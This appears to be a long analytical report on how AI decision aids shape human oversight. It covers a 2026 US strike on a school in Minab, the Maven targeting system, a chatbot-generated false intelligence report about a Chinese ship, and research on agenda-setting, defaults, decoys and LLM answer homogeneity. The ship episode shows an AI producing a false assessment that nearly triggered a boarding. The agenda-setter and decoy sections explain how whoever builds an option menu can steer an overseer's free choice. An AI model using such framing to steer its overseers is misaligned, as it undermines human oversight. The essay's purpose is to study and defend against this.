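The military has a category for schools and keeps "no-strike lists" of protected sites such as schools, hospitals and mosques, whereas the housing file had no field for a late benefit payment. Somebody had found the right fact, but it was in a place where it could not affect the target.

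Old photographs may not fully explain the error either. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military's images of the site were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, roughly two years after the play area became visible on Google Earth. The Decoder also notes that the military reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. Perhaps reviewers saw the signs of a school but read them as parts of a naval base, as Heuer's account would predict. They may also have checked something else, such as whether the coordinates matched the building.

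*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a final check with the same weakness. Human reviewers look over the targets in the day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask to have computer-vision software compare recent satellite images with older ones. But a reviewer who sees only one image and expects a military compound has little reason to ask. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab.

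### The old database and its delayed successor

The target information came from the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had described the database's shortcomings. MIDB was already more than 20 years old. It lacked the capacity for all the information that military users needed, could not use machine learning, and depended heavily on people updating records by hand. Hundreds of other military systems were connected to it, so an outdated entry could reach many users.

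In 2018, the DIA began developing a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). It planned for MARS to take in text, images and signals automatically, track military units as they moved, and include publicly available information. Such information might have helped in Minab, since the school had its own website. While developing MARS, the DIA planned only limited improvements to MIDB.

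The audit assigns the organizations involved to three roles. Contributors, such as the agency that analyzes satellite images, supply information. Producers write the authoritative records, and consumers use them. A contributor's discovery therefore protects a building only if a producer enters it in the record or a consumer hears about it some other way. If the anonymous accounts are right, neither happened with the 2019 discovery.

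GAO mainly criticized the DIA for having no comprehensive plan to consult the organizations that would use MARS, some of which did not know whether their feedback had any effect. The auditors warned that MARS could fall short of users' expectations, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence accepted their recommendation to develop a plan. The auditors did not test how many target records were wrong, so the audit shows that the system had a known weakness, but not that they specifically warned about Minab. According to the Los Angeles Times investigation, the move to MARS was years behind schedule by the time of the strike, and at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the official target database.

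### Warnings, staff cuts and pace

The target-development software contained warnings about old information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN the military had ignored repeated prompts to re-verify outdated intelligence. Cohen adds that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war.

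These accounts are compatible with the statement that nobody preparing the targets knew about the school. The warnings were about the age of the information, so a commander could not have learned from them what had changed. If they covered many targets, a commander might have seen them as routine. But the warnings called for a fresh look at the site, which could well have revealed the playground.

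The military has another check, target vetting, in which analysts test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. US doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether the review included formal vetting.

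Staff cuts had weakened a separate safeguard. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press on the record that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sharply reduced the size of the center, which stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. He also said it was well known during his time at the Pentagon that the list was out of date, so the cuts interrupted the repair of an existing problem. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people under the previous administration to reduce civilian harm, and that Hegseth eliminated their positions.

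The pace of the war put pressure on all of these checks. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), or one every 86 seconds on average. Much of the target list existed before the war, so reviewers may have had longer than that to check each target. But planners had added hundreds of locations in the final weeks before it, and three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked.

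### What Maven did

The military used Maven Smart System in the campaign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said publicly in May that US forces had used it to conduct strikes, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, The Washington Post reported. At the time, it included Anthropic's language model Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot.

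Nobody has shown publicly what Maven did with the school. Its use throughout the campaign doesn't establish that it caused this particular error. The reported figures can also mislead. The Decoder writes that Claude, running within Maven, "suggested" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Bloomberg's 1,000 is the number US forces hit. Some of those targets were probably on US lists long before Maven existed.

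Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and attributed it to human mistakes common in war. Albergotti reaches the same conclusion. Analysts choose fixed sites like the Minab base in advance, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. A former senior defense official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site was not already on a target list. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, but describes the site as part of an AI-generated target list.

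Both descriptions could be accurate. If Maven took an old entry from the database and gave it a high priority, the site would be both an old target and part of a software-generated list. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether an AI system mistook the school for a military site is too narrow, because AI is one part of a larger system for choosing targets. That argument is a good reason to investigate how Maven handled the entry, but not evidence that Maven handled it badly.

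Palantir has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data, and government agencies do write and maintain the target records. But the software's design still affects what happens to a bad record. The software can show an entry's age prominently or hide it behind a menu, and it can block a recommendation until someone has checked the entry or only display a warning.

Palantir later upgraded this part of the system, which should make Maven review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target, according to a September Bloomberg report cited in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). How much this helps will depend on what Maven checks the entry against. The same database would contain the same mistake, but recent images or public maps could show a school.

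### Weighing the explanations

Bad data is the best-supported explanation. Officials describe the information as outdated in every detailed account, and satellite images confirm that the building had changed. Military experts also told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if the military had identified it as a school, so this kind of mistake required bad data. But bad data can't explain why nobody corrected the entry in the decade after the fence went up, or why the strike went ahead despite the warnings.

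Haste is a good explanation for the warnings. The explanation rests on anonymous sources, but their account is specific and fits the number of targets. The rush in early 2026 could not have caused the failure to update the record in 2019, though it removed a chance to catch the error. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

The evidence that staffing was a cause is more mixed. Hegseth's cuts came long after the record became inaccurate, and it is uncertain whether the center would have reached this school in time. A longer decline in expertise may matter more. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill targeting jobs.

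Reliance on software has the least direct support. No public account describes an officer who doubted the target but deferred to Maven. The software's most likely contribution was indirect, by making it possible to strike so many targets so quickly. The unreleased investigation could change this assessment. According to lawmakers, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, but Central Command had not released it by July. The command also did not order the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence about a strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

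### The Chinese ship

AI played a more direct part in another incident during the same war. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Relying on anonymous sources, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in September in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

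An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyze the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The chatbot misidentified the cargo. According to CNN's account, reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials took a closer look at the analyst's report. They discovered that it had been produced with the help of AI and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

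*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying and that Central Command did not immediately comment. No public account names the chatbot or gives the analyst's exact request, so we can't tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear connection unprompted or the analyst already suspected it and asked a leading question. Heuer's account of first explanations would apply to the report's readers in either case, and to the analyst in the second.

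Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, because the analyst seems to have passed on a wrong answer without adequate checking. But if the officers who received the report didn't know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, they were trusting a colleague's report rather than a machine.

The format of the report may have made this worse. According to Brittiney V's newsletter account of the CNN story (2026), the analyst used AI again to turn the chatbot's conclusion into a standard intelligence report, the kind officers expect someone to have vetted. If this secondhand account is right, AI produced both the mistake and the professional format that made it believable.

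Human oversight eventually worked because officials examined where the claim came from as well as what it implied. But they did so just before the planned boarding, and the check would have been easier and safer when the analyst first submitted the report.

### What AI added

Most of what went wrong in Minab had happened before without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times recalls that the CIA had relied on outdated maps, and that military planners assumed it had verified the site. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff had too much work. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

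AI increased the number of mistakes that stale records can cause by letting forces strike more targets. If 1% of the entries in a target database are badly wrong and nobody rechecks them, a force that strikes 100 of these targets will make one such mistake on average, while a force that strikes 1,000 will make ten, even if the software works perfectly. Cooper said that AI tools could reduce work that once took hours or days to seconds, but analysts still had to update MIDB largely by hand. Unless checking speeds up as well, a faster campaign will depend more on old records.

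The ship incident suggests that AI can also make a weak claim look stronger. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. Heuer describes an older experiment with a similar lesson. As experienced horse-racing handicappers received more information about past races, they became more confident, but their predictions did not become more accurate.

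There is also a good case that AI could have prevented the Minab strike. Albergotti points out that a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and that software can examine far more images and documents than a team of analysts. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag suspicious sites for human review. Such a tool could check every target, including those no reviewer had thought to doubt.

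Evidence from actual use is less encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no sign that the technology had reduced it. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the rise, since the fighting may have changed in other ways too.

An automatic check would also give people more warnings to review. If it flagged 10% of 1,000 targets, analysts would have to examine 100 sites before the first day of strikes, and many would be legitimate targets. The military would have to delay those strikes until the analysts had finished. If CNN's sources are right, commanders in February already had warnings that their information was old, and chose not to wait.

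## How the author of a menu steers a free choice

A menu can steer a decision even when everything on it is true and the overseer is free to refuse. In the 1970s, economists and political scientists worked out how this happens by studying votes. They used the term "agenda-setter" for the person who decides which proposals others may choose from.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled an official who proposes a budget that voters can only approve or reject. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The law usually sets the fallback, so the official can't change it.

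The model also works with a single overseer. Suppose the options are spending levels from 0 to 100. The overseer's ideal is 50, the agenda-setter wants 100, and the fallback is 20. The overseer prefers whichever option is closer to 50. Since the fallback is 30 away from the ideal, the overseer accepts any proposal above 20 and below 80. The setter therefore proposes 79, which the overseer accepts because it is only 29 away. Spending ends up 59 points higher than the fallback but only one point closer to the overseer's ideal.

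In general, if the overseer's ideal is $m$ and the fallback $q$ is below it, the overseer accepts a proposal $x$ above the ideal when

$$x - m < m - q, \quad \text{or} \quad x < 2m - q$$

| Fallback | Distance from the ideal of 50 | The setter can get just under |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 | 30 | 80 |
| 40 | 10 | 60 |

The setter gains more when the fallback is worse for the overseer, unless the fallback is 50 or higher. In that case the setter gains nothing, because any increase would move the outcome further from the overseer's ideal.

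In this example, the setter doesn't lie and the overseer doesn't make a mistake. A longer menu doesn't necessarily help the overseer. If the setter offers 79, 85 and 95, the overseer still picks 79.

If the overseer may add an option, the setter's power disappears, because the overseer adds 50 and chooses it. But somebody has to work out the details of that option. Suppose this effort is as unwelcome to the overseer as moving $c$ points away from the ideal. The overseer will then put up with any proposal below

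$$50 + \min(c, 30)$$

When $c$ is 10, the setter can get almost 60. When $c$ is 30 or more, the right to add an option makes no difference, and the limit is 80 again. The right is therefore worth less to an overseer with ten minutes to decide than to one with a week and a staff.

### School budgets and federal programs

Oregon's school boards made such offers in practice. Each year, a board had to ask voters to approve any budget above a legal limit. The limit was based on the district's spending in 1916, plus 6% a year, so it had little to do with what schools needed in the 1970s. In many districts it was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with low limits would spend more than similar districts with high ones, because their voters had more to lose by rejecting a budget. They were still developing a statistical test when they published the paper, so it explains how the effect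 could arise but doesn't measure it.

The setter in their model wants the largest budget that voters will approve, but may want it in good faith. They point out that a school superintendent may sincerely believe more spending on schools is good for the community.

In another of their examples, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. But with a take-it-or-leave-it vote, the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a new one so expensive that all of them would have preferred a cheaper design.

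Romer and Rosenthal also applied the model to a 1976 bill in the US Congress that would have required lawmakers to review federal programs every five years, starting from a budget of zero. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but a fallback of zero strengthens an agency's position if the agency controls the proposal and lawmakers can't let its program lapse. Congress can also act as the setter when it sends the president a spending bill, because the president has to choose between the amounts in the bill and whatever funding applies without it.

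### The order of votes in a group

When several overseers decide together, the agenda-setter may not have to leave out any options to steer the choice. Suppose three managers at a housing office have a grant to spend on boiler repairs, debt advice or rent relief. They rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Repairs | Debt advice | Rent relief |
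| Manager 2 | Rent relief | Repairs | Debt advice |
| Manager 3 | Debt advice | Rent relief | Repairs |

The managers prefer repairs to debt advice, debt advice to rent relief, and rent relief to repairs, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. *Multidimensional Spatial Voting*, a set of university lecture slides, uses the same pattern to introduce voting cycles. If the managers vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the order of the votes decides which option wins.

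| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs or debt advice | Repairs | Repairs or rent relief | Rent relief |
| Debt advice or rent relief | Debt advice | Debt advice or repairs | Repairs |
| Rent relief or repairs | Rent relief | Rent relief or debt advice | Debt advice |

The option that enters last always wins unless the managers think ahead, and even then the order affects the result. Suppose the first vote is between repairs and debt advice. The managers can foresee that in the second vote repairs would lose to rent relief, while debt advice would beat it. Their first vote is therefore a choice between rent relief and debt advice, and debt advice wins. When managers think ahead, each of the three possible orders produces a different winner.

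Options often differ in more than one respect, such as how much to spend and where to spend it. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that in such cases majority cycles generally extend to almost every option, so a series of majority votes can lead from nearly any option to nearly any other. An agenda-setter can therefore design a sequence of pairwise votes that ends almost anywhere, even at an outcome that every member considers worse than some other option. McKelvey notes that the conditions for this are weak. Members' preferences must be continuous, and no two members may have the same preferences over even a small range of options.

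In practice, an agenda setter would need to know the members' preferences well and might have to hold many votes. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller also found that it is much easier to move a group toward the center of its members' views than away from it, and they concluded that plausible agendas will probably produce outcomes near the center. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a complex committee decision in which the researchers took part. It concludes that controlling the agenda can be enough to control a group's decision, but only in some circumstances, whose limits were still unknown.

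A cycle can also arise when one person compares options by several measures. Suppose an operator is choosing among three aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel, and prefers whichever aircraft is better on two of the three. If the measures rank the aircraft the way the managers rank their options, the operator's preferences will form a cycle. If software then presented the aircraft in pairs, the order of the pairs would determine the choice. The operator could avoid this by comparing all three aircraft together and deciding how much each measure matters.

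### Defaults

These models assume that people know what they want and that presentation doesn't affect it. Experiments on defaults show that presentation can have a large effect. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people. Each study compared people who got an option unless they opted out with people who had to opt in. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations ($d = 0.68$). In studies of yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

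Defaults had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 cases, no significant effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. They worked better when people saw them as advice or as the status quo. An option that a decision aid has preselected could easily look like advice.

*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, compared with 42% when they had to opt in. When there was no default and participants had to make an active choice, 79% chose to donate. Most of the gap therefore came from the opt-in form discouraging people from donating.

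Defaults also influence experts at work. Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, reviewed 18 hospital studies. All nine changes to defaults in those studies shifted clinicians' behavior in the intended direction. In one study, staff ordered a platelet count after 7% of platelet transfusions. This rose to 59.4% when the software preselected the test, and fell back to 7.5% when the researchers removed the preselection. The reversal is good evidence that the default caused the increase.

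People may not notice this influence. *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* reports interviews with 16 surgeons after the default in their software was lowered from 30 doses to 12. None knew about the change, but ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses. Some of those ten mistakenly believed they hadn't. Some surgeons said they trusted the default to indicate the right amount, while others said it was easier to accept.

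A default can change many individual choices without changing the average. In another study in the review, hospitals introduced a default of 10 or 20 opioid tablets for patients going home. The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, but the average number of tablets per prescription stayed about the same.

*Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a 2026 meta-analysis, examines nudges that encourage clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from treatment. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. In randomized trials, nudges multiplied the odds of the desired outcome by 2.2. If 20% of patients would otherwise have had such a conversation, this would raise the figure to about 35%.

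The hospital evidence has weaknesses. Raban and colleagues judged only one of the 18 studies to have a low risk of bias, and that study didn't test a default. They also excluded software with predictive algorithms. Their results show that clinicians often accept what is already filled in on an order form, but they might be more skeptical of a treatment that an AI system recommends.

### Decoys and middle options

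A decoy is an option that few people choose but that makes a similar option look better. Suppose an official has to choose between a fast, expensive evacuation plan and a slow, cheap one, and the software adds a third plan that costs as much as the fast one but takes slightly longer. Nobody has a reason to choose the third plan, but it gives the official an easy comparison that favors the fast one.

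Suppose officials originally split evenly between the two plans. After the software adds the decoy, 50% choose the fast plan, 40% the cheap one and 10% the decoy. The fast plan's absolute share is still 50%, but its share relative to the cheap plan has risen from 50% to 56%. *Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023) pooled 29,538 observations from 23 papers and found that decoys reliably raise the relative share of the option they resemble but only weakly raise its absolute share. Decoys therefore often hurt the competitor more than they help the favored option. An older meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found that decoys take more share from lower-quality competitors than from higher-quality ones.

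*The Limits of Attraction* (2014) questions whether the effect matters in practice. It argues that decoys work in highly simplified examples, but that people can't make the necessary comparisons as easily when they judge quality from something like a photograph. Unfortunately, many decision aids present options as rows of numbers, much like those examples. Still, changing the layout of options on a screen can cancel or reverse the effect, so it would be hard to predict what a decoy would do in a new system.

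People also tend to avoid extremes. An official who would choose a $2 million security upgrade over a $4 million one may choose the $4 million upgrade when the menu also includes one for $8 million. *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011) analyzed 83 comparisons and found that adding an option increased, on average, both the relative and absolute share of the option that became the middle one. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016), with 142 observations, confirmed that people choose middle options more often than others. But the effect varied by up to three times its average size, depending on how researchers set up the choice and measured the result.

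In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets. An option seems less extreme when the list contains others near the same end. In the spending example, a setter who wants 100 could offer 60, 79, 90 and 95. An overseer with firm preferences would take 60, but one who is unsure may see 79 as a reasonable compromise.

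Most of this research concerns consumer products. Cai and Pleskac (2025), in *Mapping Context Effects Across Preference, Perception, And Belief-based Judgments*, examined the options used in 57 papers and found them clustered in a small part of the range of possible arrangements. In their own experiments, which used a game with falling balloons and covered much more of that range, a third option still influenced how people compared the other two. This makes it more likely that the effects extend beyond shopping, but the experiments didn't measure how strongly they affect a doctor or commander choosing among real plans.

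### What remains after correcting for publication bias

A large 2022 meta-analysis of nudges by Mertens and colleagues found an average effect of $d = 0.43$. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results can be much too high. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with a method that estimates how many results are missing. The average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study.

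| Type of nudge | Uncorrected effect ($d$) | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as simpler wording | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults and the range of options | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The data favored an average effect of zero by about 34 to 1 for information. For structure, the type that matters most for option menus, the data were about evenly balanced between an effect and no effect, but favored an effect by 3 to 1 when the researchers used only the most precise results.

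In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) applied a different correction to the same collection of studies. They estimate that insignificant or negative results were published at 8.3% of the rate for significant positive ones. Their corrected average is 0.17, with a standard error of 0.13, so the true average could easily be zero.

Critics object that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular nudge. The blog Data Colada argued that averaging such different interventions is meaningless. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the correction models in two 2022 reanalyses assume a bell curve of true effects. Under that assumption, the rarity of published negative results implies that many went unpublished. Another possible explanation is that most nudges do very little and a few work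 well. Among effects in the intended direction, the same models imply averages of 0.26 and 0.44.

The objection about variation is convincing, and Maier and colleagues themselves say that some nudges may work. The averages for positive effects are less informative. If effects followed a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive ones would average about 0.4 even though half of all nudges backfired. Such an average therefore doesn't help a designer predict whether a new nudge will work. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a review of 14 meta-analyses that found no reliable way to identify the conditions in which nudges succeed.

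Nudges have also had smaller effects outside academic studies. In a 2022 comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, cited in the newsletter Regression to the Meat, the average effect was about 8.7 percentage points in academic studies but 1.4 points when government teams used nudges. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similarly negative conclusion about climate programs after correcting for publication bias.

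The evidence is strongest for defaults. Their effects are large in many studies, and in the platelet example the effect disappeared when the default was removed. Even so, 27 percentage points is probably too high an estimate for a new setting. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated their average, but they warn that one of their tests can mislead when results vary this much. Experiments have established the relative effects of decoys and middle options well, but the practical size of those effects is uncertain. There is little reason to expect reminders and simpler wording to have any effect on average.

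### When the software has no aim

A decision aid can steer people even if it has no goals. If it lists options alphabetically and a committee votes on them in that order, the order can determine which option wins when the committee's majority preferences form a cycle. If a generator produces several slightly worse versions of one plan, they can act as decoys that make that plan more attractive. Whoever designs a prescription form has to either fill in a default number of doses or leave the box blank, and either choice may affect what doctors prescribe.

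The setter's result requires more than this. Suppose the software has no aim and proposes spending levels at random between 0 and 100, one per case. With a fallback of 20, the overseer accepts proposals between 20 and 80, which average 50. Many individual decisions are poor, but the accepted proposals show no push toward higher spending. Now suppose the software's proposals always fall between 60 and 90, perhaps because its developers designed it to minimize delays and faster plans cost more. The overseer accepts those below 80, and the average accepted proposal is 70, which is 20 points above the overseer's ideal. The software's systematic tilt produces this gap even though the software still has no aim.

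A fixed tilt steers the overseer less effectively than a strategic setter because it doesn't adapt when the fallback changes. If the fallback improves to 40, the overseer rejects every proposal between 60 and 90, whereas a strategic setter would offer 59. Software could adapt in this way only if it could learn what the overseer will accept. An auditor could test whether it adapts by changing the fallback and checking whether the proposals change in response.

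Missing options can also bias decisions. Random gaps in a schema make some decisions worse without favoring any side, but gaps often have a common cause. In the earlier housing example, all four remedies missing from the file are easier on the tenant than eviction, so caseworkers who choose only from the menu will repeatedly be too harsh, even if nobody intended it.

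## Option lists produced by AI: narrower, wider and deliberately short

A language model has no fixed list of remedies like the one in the housing file. If a caseworker asks it what to do about a tenant in arrears, it could suggest a boiler repair, a three-week pause or anything else it can put into words. But some suggestions turn up in almost every answer and others hardly ever do. This happens even with trivial requests. According to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, the model Qwen3 answers "Wednesday" about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and four cities make up 75% of the answers Google's Gemma-3 gives when asked to name a city.

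### Why typical options come first

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Suppose 60% of the texts about a problem recommend plan A, 30% plan B and 10% plan C. A model that has learned these texts perfectly will recommend A in 60% of its answers, so a person who asks once will probably get A.

The settings that control how the software picks words can remove C altogether. The software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, but a common setting limits it to the most likely words whose probabilities together reach 90%. If each plan were a single word, A and B together would reach 90%, so C would never appear.

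Developers then tune the model on people's judgments of its answers, which usually favors typical answers further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this effect to the raters. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset. In each pair, raters had marked both answers to the same question as equally correct, but they still tended to find an answer more helpful if an untuned model assigned it a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and relate it to psychological research showing that people like familiar text that is easy to read.

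Even a small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before tuning, $\alpha$ the strength of the raters' bias, and $\beta$ the strength with which training holds the model near its starting point. Among equally useful answers, the tuned model's probabilities follow

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If the three plans are equally good, tuning changes how often the model recommends them as follows.

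| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning ($\gamma = 1$) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| $\gamma = 4$ | 94% | 6% | Under 0.1% |

Tuning can also suppress a minority view even when raters have no bias toward familiar text. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 40% prefer B to A, and the untuned model recommends each equally often. Under the standard method, the tuned model's odds of recommending A over B are $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model recommends A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that this exaggeration occurs when different groups' preferences conflict, and proposes a training method that lets developers control variety separately.

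An experiment in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) isolates the effect of preferences by training copies of the same model on the same human-written answers. One version weighted all answers equally, and another gave more weight to the answers people preferred. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the preference-weighted version fit people's preferences better but assigned lower probability to the full range of answers people had written.

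### Which stage of training is responsible

Researchers disagree about how much of the sameness comes from preference tuning. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested four open models after each training stage. Most of the convergence was present after the first stage, instruction tuning, in which a model trains on example questions and answers. The later stages, including preference tuning, increased it only modestly.

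Their next experiment suggests that the preference for typical answers begins even earlier. They trained an untuned model on a small set of examples that included "Time is a sandwich" as a metaphor for time. The trained model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers and did not pick up the sandwich metaphor. When the single added metaphor was already the model's most common one, its share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Teaching the model an implausible metaphor took five to seven copies of it.

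Untuned models can show the same behavior. When Fortier and colleagues asked one to complete a metaphor about time, its comparisons ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request, 87% of its answers were about a river. Those words seem to have been enough to bring out a helpful assistant's typical answer.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and the later stage of preference tuning reduced it. After preference tuning, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, all the answers had the same meaning. That test checks whether models repeat common falsehoods, so some of the agreement is desirable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that a model can also end up more varied than the data it is supposed to imitate,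 depending on the model and the dataset.

These results are compatible if models learn the typical answers from text and preference tuning strengthens those answers by different amounts in different models. Fortier and colleagues studied metaphors on only five topics in their training experiments, so it is too early to say that preference tuning has little effect on advice. Their findings do suggest that a housing office could not make a model propose unusual remedies just by adding an example of each to the model's training data.

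Developers have a good reason to accept some loss of variety. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested Meta's Llama-3-8B and found that the untuned model's answers were 3.15 times as diverse as the tuned version's, but the tuned version scored 5.95 times as high on quality. The quality score came from a reward model, software that imitates human ratings, so it may be biased toward familiar text, as the raters are. Still, untuned models often ramble or fail to answer the question, and an overseer can't use incoherent options.

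### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

The best-known study of this sameness is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues. They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, 15.2% of which involved brainstorming. In the main experiment, they asked each of 25 models 100 such questions, 50 times per question. They then used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how similar two answers were from these lists, with 1 as the highest score.

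When one model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a line of phone cases. Two models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, though both belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family and may have shared much of their training.

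The similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how two answers with different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. They instead measured pairs of answers to the same question that contained different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

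This accounts for much of the reported effect, but not all of it. In a version of the original experiment that used a setting meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, roughly two to three times the rate that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. They also had newer models write 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% mentioned a river.

The evidence shows that models repeat themselves, but not whether they do so more than people would. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers, but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models, so there is still no reliable human sample for comparison.

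### More options and more different options

The number of options is a poor measure of how much choice the overseer has. Suppose a staff officer proposes three plans: a strike from the north, a strike from the south and a cyberattack. Software proposes ten: eight strikes from the north with different departure times, one strike from the south and one cyberattack. The software's list is longer but adds no new approach.

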